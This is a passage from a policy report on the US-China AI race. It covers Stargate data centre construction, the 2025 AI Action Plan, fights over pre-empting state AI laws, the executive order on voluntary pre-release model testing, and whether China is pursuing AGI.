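| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Unknown |

Abilene is the only site known to be running. Its 1.2 gigawatts include cooling and lighting, and the computers use 824 megawatts. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by November 1. If so, OpenAI has about an eighth of the planned power, and Abilene has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, two-thirds that of the Memphis data centre. Epoch AI puts Abilene's cost at $31 billion, or 6 per cent of the $500 billion goal. The partners have spent more than that, since work is also under way at the other sites. Epoch AI thinks there is still time to finish by 2029, but warns that financing, equipment and political opposition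 could cause delays.

OpenAI's own figures are much higher because it counts contracted capacity. In April 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The total included two gigawatts from Amazon, which is not a Stargate partner. That month, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene was running at 0.3 gigawatts.

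OpenAI and Oracle also gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, which Microsoft took over, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says that Oracle called reports of trouble at the site "false and incorrect", and that Bloomberg, which first reported the trouble, confirmed that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track.

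The largest new plan is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 for about eight gigawatts of computing power. OpenAI didn't use the Stargate name in the announcement. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, but construction will run until 2032, three years after Stargate's original deadline.

Nvidia made this deal possible. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of that loss. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* stresses that this is a guarantee, not money Nvidia plans to spend. Nvidia has an obvious reason to offer the guarantee, because the site will use only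 Nvidia's chips, probably hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

Oracle also had to reassure investors, who had spent weeks asking whether it could afford the work for its OpenAI contract. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on November 20 the company said it had all the money it needed for the contract, after raising about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt that month.

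### From Abu Dhabi to a ban on building abroad

In May 2025, a week after Trump visited the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

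OpenAI had already cited competition with China to argue for such projects. Its November 2024 paper suggested data centres in the Gulf as part of an economic bloc big enough to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. OpenAI described the programme that includes Stargate UAE as "rooted in democratic values", although its partner there is a hereditary monarchy. Money was another attraction, as the Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites in return, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*.

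The project reflected a large change in American policy. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, about five times what the whole country could have imported through 2027 under the basic cap in Biden's Diffusion Rule.

The Stargate UAE site is running late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise that the first phase would be ready by September 2026, but in July Epoch AI expected it in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. OpenAI has also paused a site in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

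On November 20, 2026, Trump turned against overseas data centres, telling reporters that he wouldn't let American companies build them and that any company that did would pay a "tremendous tax". He objected to one planned for Finland and said that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to The Post Millennial's *Trump will NOT allow US companies to build overseas data centers*.

Trump didn't explain how China would take a data centre in Finland. He may have meant that Chinese companies rent computing time in data centres abroad, but the Commerce Department had restricted that four days earlier without stopping anyone from building them. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Trump had not discussed the ban with his advisers and gave no tax rate or timetable. Only Congress can impose a tax, and Democrats will control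 both chambers from January. It's unclear whether a ban would affect Stargate UAE, since the company building it is Emirati.

Within 18 months, people had cited competition with China as a reason both to build data centers in Abu Dhabi and to build none abroad. If compute decides the race, a ban on building abroad makes sense only if the companies can build the same capacity at home, but many Americans don't want data centers near them.

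### Local opposition

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures that Ballotpedia had counted by November 20, IBTimes UK reports. Such measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the result overstates national opposition. But national opinion has worsened too. In a Pew survey in September, 54 per cent of Americans called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January, and half thought them mostly bad for household energy costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, more than 500 American moratoriums on data centres are in force or under way. Lordstown, which has a Stargate site, has banned further data centres, and Stargate's Michigan site also faces local resistance.

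Promises of jobs have not settled the matter. In 2024 OpenAI estimated that a data centre would employ 80 people for every 100 megawatts. In Ohio it expects about 8,000 megawatts to create 2,500 permanent jobs, or roughly 31 for every 100 megawatts.

Supporters of data centres often respond to opposition by citing competition with China. When Crusoe opened the first buildings at Abilene, its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said they had gone up with "the velocity required to help America win the AI race", according to Crusoe (2025). The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported "indications" that Chinese propaganda was behind the opposition, but gave no evidence. Even if Chinese accounts spread such messages, residents have their own reason to object, because their electricity bills have gone up.

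Competition with China is also a poor answer to local complaints about a data centre, because it isn't a reason to build in one town rather than another. Trump more or less admitted this in November, when he said that if companies couldn't build in Texas or California, they would go to West Virginia. He advised communities to bargain, saying, "They have plenty of money. Take it."

OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion. When it announced the Pike County lease, it promised that the project would pay for its own power lines and recirculate its cooling water, and it offered $40 million for local priorities such as schools and health care. The announcement didn't mention China. In November OpenAI was also considering a friendlier name for data centres, "compute campuses", according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

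The opposition could soon affect Stargate directly. Three of its seven American sites are in Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that on November 19 Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for the Shackelford County site. The developer's earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

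## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan do in the name of the race, and what became of safety rules?

On July 23, 2025, six months after the Stargate launch, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), a national strategy with the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. David Sacks, Marco Rubio and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed the introduction. They argued for "global dominance" on largely commercial grounds, writing that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted Rubio as calling victory "non-negotiable".

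The 2025 AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so the race it describes differs from the sprint that Leopold Aschenbrenner had described a year earlier. It names China only when discussing the country's fast-growing power grid, censorship in Chinese AI models and Chinese influence on international standards. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries", "rivals" and "competitors".

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. GovCIO's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 actions under them, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. CSET stressed that the actions were proposals and covered only what the federal government could do with its own powers.

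Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of the plan into effect. One told agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, and another sped up the building of data centres, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The third set up a programme to export the American AI stack.

### Deregulation, electricity and exports

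The 2025 AI Action Plan said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead in AI. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, began under Biden, in case any placed an undue burden on AI.

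There was little federal AI regulation to repeal. Biden's main order on AI, which Trump had already revoked, contained only two principal kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. States had gone further, so the Action Plan asked agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related money, though it also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

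Some of the changes had no obvious connection with a race. Officials told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, citing free speech. Removing them won't help American models outperform Chinese ones, and the administration was already ending diversity programmes across the government.

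Competition with China is a better reason for the measures on electricity. The officials wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. They proposed to exempt more data-centre work from environmental review, consider a nationwide water permit and open federal land to developers. They also wanted to keep old power plants running and embrace geothermal energy, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. They didn't mention solar or wind power, which a government interested only in speed would probably have included. In the introduction, they promised to reject "radical climate dogma", a goal Trump had for reasons other than competition with China.

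The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed selling American AI to allies and denying advanced chips to adversaries. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose export packages, and other agencies would help close the deals. The plan warned that if America didn't meet its allies' demand, they would turn to its rivals. To keep chips from adversaries, it proposed location checks on advanced chips, closer monitoring for smuggling, and restrictions on the component systems inside chipmaking machines. If allies supplied what America had banned, America should use tariffs and its foreign direct product rules against them.

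The 2025 AI Action Plan called denying compute to adversaries a matter of national security. Eight days before the plan's release, Nvidia had announced that it would resume sales of H20 chips to China. The plan does not explain how such sales fit with the aim of denying compute to adversaries.

### The safety measures in the plan

The plan contains a good deal of safety work, which its critics often overlook. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio acknowledged that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), ways to control AI systems, and ways to make them withstand deliberate attacks.

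The AI Action Plan also called for the government to test the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyber attacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. The officials reasoned that because American models were ahead, the dangers found in them would be a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

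The strictest measure concerned biology. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA, and AI might help somebody design a dangerous sequence. The AI Action Plan proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

The 2025 AI Action Plan didn't treat all safety work as a drag on the race. It argued that the armed forces would get more out of AI if they could predict what it would do. But it didn't require AI companies to test new models or hold any back. The government would fund research and offer tests, and companies would decide when to release their models.

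### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies made the most progress where they could spend money, run tests or use land they already owned. By March 2026, CAISI was testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). CAISI had also reported that models from China's DeepSeek advanced Communist Party narratives. By June, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Mintz's *AI* (2026) reported in August that the administration had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which brings AI into scientific research at more than 15 agencies.

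| Measure in the plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy only ideologically neutral language models | Trump signed an order when the plan came out |
| Speed up data-centre permits and open federal land | Trump signed an order, and OpenAI agreed to rent a data centre on federal land in Ohio |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Five leading developers had agreements with CAISI |
| Test Chinese models for propaganda | CAISI had published findings on DeepSeek |
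| Use AI in science | The administration had committed over $5 billion |
| Limit funds for states with burdensome AI laws | Trump signed an order in December 2025, but agencies were slow to carry it out |
| Check the location of exported chips | Nvidia had announced tracking for some customers, and Congress was considering a requirement |
| Deny advanced compute to adversaries | BIS approved almost 880,000 chips for China, then restricted rentals abroad |

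The last row shows the clearest departure from the plan. The row on state funds covers the part that met the most resistance.

### The attempt to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Congress can use it to stop states from regulating AI, but a president can't do so by executive order alone.

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws through their 2025 budget bill. It contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws until July 1, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted for removal once they had lost. Still, although both parties wanted to beat China, that was not enough to make senators give up their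 states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a major part in stopping the moratorium.

The funding clause in the Action Plan, published three weeks later, was a milder means to the same end. Republicans in Congress made a second attempt, which also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. During that attempt, a draft executive order leaked, and the White House delayed the order amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. The final version limited what the White House would ask Congress to override (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

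Trump signed that order on December 11, 2025. Its stated policy was to sustain America's "global AI dominance" through "minimally burdensome" national rules, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025). The attorney general had to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, and states with such laws would lose some of their funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

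The task force began work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's review had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which its rules would implicitly override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power.

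Informal pressure achieved more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who used to work for Google, proposed a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it never reached a vote. He told NPR that the administration had sent a one-line memo calling the bill unfixable and contrary to its AI agenda (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

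Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI against the original law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new law relies on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it drops important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had reasons other than the lawsuits for changing the law.

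In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that 50 different sets of state rules threatened to "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

Sacks was combining an argument about the race with China and an argument about the cost of complying with many different state laws. The cost argument would hold even if China had no AI companies. It supports a single national rule, but that rule could be strict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions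 and doesn't depend on whether the US or China is ahead.

To show that state laws endanger the lead over China, Sacks would also need evidence that they slow down the leading laboratories. Some of these laws could hardly do that. Texas, a Republican state, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which doesn't affect how quickly OpenAI can train a model. But laws that require audits or safety tests before release could at least delay a product.

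In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed barring states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while still letting states regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

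In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It would bar new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan announced that she would rewrite the bill as a "floor", which would override weaker state laws but let states keep any that protect people more than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of the month, and Trahan might go ahead without him, Lau and colleagues report. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Believers in a race to AGI expect this process to decide the race.

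As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. At a panel on December 1, Fiefia said he would bring back his Utah bill. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia used the speed of AI to defend the states' freedom to respond, while people who believe in a race usually cite it as a reason to regulate less.

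### The order that Trump called off

The clearest test of the China argument came in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

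The draft executive order was much weaker. Gizmodo published the text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Under the draft, the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. The draft ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Most of the rest concerned the government's own computer security.

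Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

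Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Less is known about what Musk and Zuckerberg told Trump, but the Miami Herald reported that they were said to have reservations about economic damage, while OpenAI was said to favour the idea.

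Bessent, by contrast, reportedly wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing of the most advanced models mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the order, agreed with its critics that a laboratory that waits 90 days releases its model later than one that doesn't, and that CAISI might not have the staff to keep up. They cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. But they thought the cyber threat justified the delay. They warned that without an agreed process, officials would still seek access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

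### Ninety days or thirty

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. Apart from small changes in wording, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) closely matches the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The government would now get access for up to 30 days instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The commerce secretary also gained a formal role in the consultations, where the draft had named only the head of NIST. As in the draft, the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, the government helps choose the trusted partners, and participation is voluntary.

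Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a release. He had checked with lawyers that the 30 days were calendar days, not working days. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, as quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 could matter. If closed models lead open-weight ones in cyber ability by six to seven months, as Epoch AI later estimated, a 90-day wait would use up almost half of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a sixth. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

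But a review delays a model's release, not the research behind it. While the NSA examined one model, its developer could keep training the next, and the American government would have the new capability before anyone else outside the company. Waiting would therefore hurt the United States more in a contest for customers than in a contest for the most powerful AI. Both versions also set only a maximum review time, and the scheme was voluntary, so on paper the draft need not have delayed anybody.

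Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks might have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". CSIS saw the document more as a compromise between officials worried about cyber attacks and others worried about innovation and the US lead over China.

### Tighter control without a law

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its newest model, Fable, ending public access to both. On June 26, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system created without clear authority from Congress.

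Some people on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued when Trump signed the order that it would lead to compulsory approval, and said in late June that events had proved this correct. It attributed the action against Fable to security fears. So Sacks's worry that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory was reasonable. But the Commerce Department used powers it already had, and cancelling the order for good would not have removed them.

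In May, Trump cited the rivalry with China as a reason not to examine models for 90 days. The same rivalry could also be a reason to use export controls to take a model off the market.

Under the same order, the administration also launched a clearing house called GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry jointly look for and fix software flaws. Officials finished the order's voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't establish which models it covered. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether 30 days is the limit. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's handling of security flaws had departed from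 the Action Plan and left the market uncertain.

In late September the White House returned to a lighter approach when Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord that he described as "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls to stop their models from hacking other systems, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They said that making these promises law might make sense "over time", but did not ask Congress to do so immediately.

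On December 3 officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The signatories include Meta and Musk's SpaceX, so Zuckerberg and Musk may have objected in May more to waiting for the government than to being checked. They may also have accepted the commitments because nobody can enforce them.

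### Did the China argument change the outcome?

The race argument delayed the order by 12 days and probably helped to cut the longest review by 60 days, though even that may overstate its effect. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the postponement was that Trump "just hates regulation", and companies had a commercial reason to want shorter reviews whatever China was doing. Some reports also blamed the cancellation on chief executives who couldn't attend. These accounts come mostly from anonymous people with a side in the dispute, so they can't establish Trump's motives.

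Trump refused to sign an order on May 21 but signed one with the same structure on June 2, though America's position relative to China had hardly changed. If he had believed that any official review would endanger the lead, he should have refused the second order too. By then officials were worried about Mythos, and citing competition with China could shorten the review but not remove the cyber threat.

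The race argument may have had more influence before anyone wrote the draft. Hassett's idea of licensing models like medicines met resistance from the industry and other White House officials, and it never entered the text. Nobody has published records of those discussions, so it's impossible to say how much of the resistance was about China. Vance's public comments two days before the planned ceremony show that the race was at least one consideration. He said the president wanted America to "win the AI race against all other countries", and that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

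### Would Americans accept slower AI?

Trump's advisers seem to have been more worried about delay than the public was. CSIS summarises the polls as showing that Americans "overwhelmingly prefer" federal regulation of AI, even if it could slow innovation, but gives no percentages, sample sizes or question wording. The wording matters because people may readily accept "slower innovation" but hesitate if told that China would pull ahead. They may also answer differently about a 30-day wait than about a ban lasting years. The summary is therefore good evidence that many people want rules, but only weakly indicates how much delay they would tolerate.

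In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The result combines worries about electricity bills with worries about dangerous models. Some voters may also have chosen a candidate for promising more data centres, though local ballots on data centres suggest that this view was less common.

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS think the public's distrust of AI could make America lose its lead. AI companies need enormous numbers of people and businesses to use their products, and people who don't trust AI are less likely to use it. The Action Plan partly supports this view. In it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that slow adoption, more than a shortage of good models, was holding back the benefits of AI. They listed distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks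 among the causes, but they also listed complicated regulation, so they could still argue for fewer rules. If distrust is a large part of the problem, though, a safety rule that people believe in could help the United States in the contest over everyday use, even if it delayed each new model by a month.

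## Is China running the same race?

The race argument depends on China racing too. The AGI version requires that Chinese leaders expect AGI, want to reach it before the Americans do, and direct money and chips towards it. Many specialists in Chinese AI policy doubt that they do, although the case for doubt was stronger in early 2025 than it is now.

### What Beijing has asked for

The State Council set out China's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, in August 2025. It calls for officials and companies to use AI in science, manufacturing, education, health care and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.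 *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) finds the same view in the official recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which treat AI as a general-purpose technology for modernising the whole economy.

Some of the follow-up is basic schooling. Beijing wants every schoolchild to be literate in AI by 2030, and Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year in each grade, according to The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Lessons for seven-year-olds take a long time to bring benefits. A government that expected AGI to settle the race by 2028 could still offer them, but they would not be its most obvious priority.

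Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies how China makes AI policy, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* describes AI+ as a plan for spreading AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders believe its technology and economy are. In a period of control, Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence to release it to the public, a delay that is hard to reconcile with a race.

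The Five-Year Plan itself, published in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this as a sign that the government has not committed to any one approach. The plan's sentence on general AI sets no date or target, whereas the 2017 plan gave dates for catching up with other countries and then leading them.

### Chips and money

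A state that wanted AGI quickly would probably gather its best chips in a few places to train the largest possible models. China has not done so. Its national schemes to link data centres and move computing work to its western provinces share out capacity among many users. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024. In theory that was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips went into small, scattered clusters, many of them underused.

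Those who believe China is racing to AGI reply that it would build giant clusters if American export controls didn't keep the best chips out. This was a good answer until Washington offered to sell H200s to China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. That decision is evidence against a sprint, because leaders who thought AGI was two years away would have had every reason to take the chips. It is still consistent with a long contest, since leaders preparing for a 20-year rivalry might well refuse them.

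Chinese spending is also much lower. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By early 2026 they had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, and their plans have grown since. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for cloud and AI hardware, which ChinaTalk calls the largest AI infrastructure investment ever by a private Chinese company. The state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for the AI industry over five years.

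| Spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | $410 billion | $650 billion announced |
| Alibaba (yearly average of its plan) | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China (yearly average of its programme) | $28 billion | $28 billion |

The average American company in this group therefore spent almost six times as much as Alibaba planned to in 2025, and over nine times as much in 2026. The table leaves out Tencent, ByteDance, the provinces and much else, so it does not compare whole countries. The Bank of China's money includes loans and insurance, and covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models.

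The gap is just as wide among the start-ups. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI laboratories, has raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Qian, salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of American ones, so each dollar pays for more research, though it doesn't buy more chips.

In the Brookings article, Kyle Chan thinks that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress". They try to get more out of limited compute, give their models away so that people everywhere will build on them, and put AI into physical products. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a smartphone whose assistant operates apps by itself, and Chinese companies are trying to make thousands of humanoid robots. Chan attributes this partly to government policy and partly to necessity. The two are hard to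 separate, because a company that can't get 100,000 of the best chips has an obvious reason to say that it cares about efficiency.

### A term with two meanings

Much of the disagreement concerns a Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). English translators usually translate it as "artificial general intelligence", but the first two characters mean "general-purpose" or "in common use", so the term can refer either to a machine as intelligent as a person or to a program that does several jobs.

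In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for the development of 通用人工智能, the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, such as a system that only recognises faces. That suggests the leaders meant general-purpose AI in the broad sense. The industry ministry then listed the subject alongside the metaverse and offered funding under the same heading for data centres with 1,024 chips each, far smaller than Stargate's.

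Businesses use the English abbreviation "AGI" loosely too. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to first define AGI and specify whom they mean by China.

The case for translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" rather than "AGI" has become weaker, though. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that translation for 2017 but not for 2026, because the new Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. There would be little reason to do that if the term only meant general-purpose AI, so the plan probably means AGI or something close to it. However, it says only that China will explore ways to get there.

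### The case that Beijing wants AGI

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest dissent in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that a government can pursue both applications and AGI, which are usually presented as alternatives. Widespread use of AI brings in revenue and political support, and better general models give companies more to deploy. A plan full of applications therefore doesn't show that a government is indifferent to AGI.

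Johnson then traces the idea through official texts. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. Beijing's city government later published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

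Johnson is right that a country can pursue applications and AGI together, but his reading of the national documents is less convincing. He concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not mention AGI, and the parts of AI+ that he quotes and calls "AGI-adjacent" deal with software agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. By that standard, Trump's Action Plan, which doesn't mention AGI either, would also be an AGI strategy.

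His better evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a new institute that the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human being, and a mistranslation can't explain that. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) also reports that China's leading state-funded institutes are looking for routes to AGI other than large language models.

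The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and thinks that an AI must be able to interact with the physical world. The institute's research is long-term and follows a different path from the one American companies are taking. If Zhu is right, counting chips is the wrong way to measure China's effort, but he may be wrong, in which case Beijing has put some of its AGI money into a dead end.

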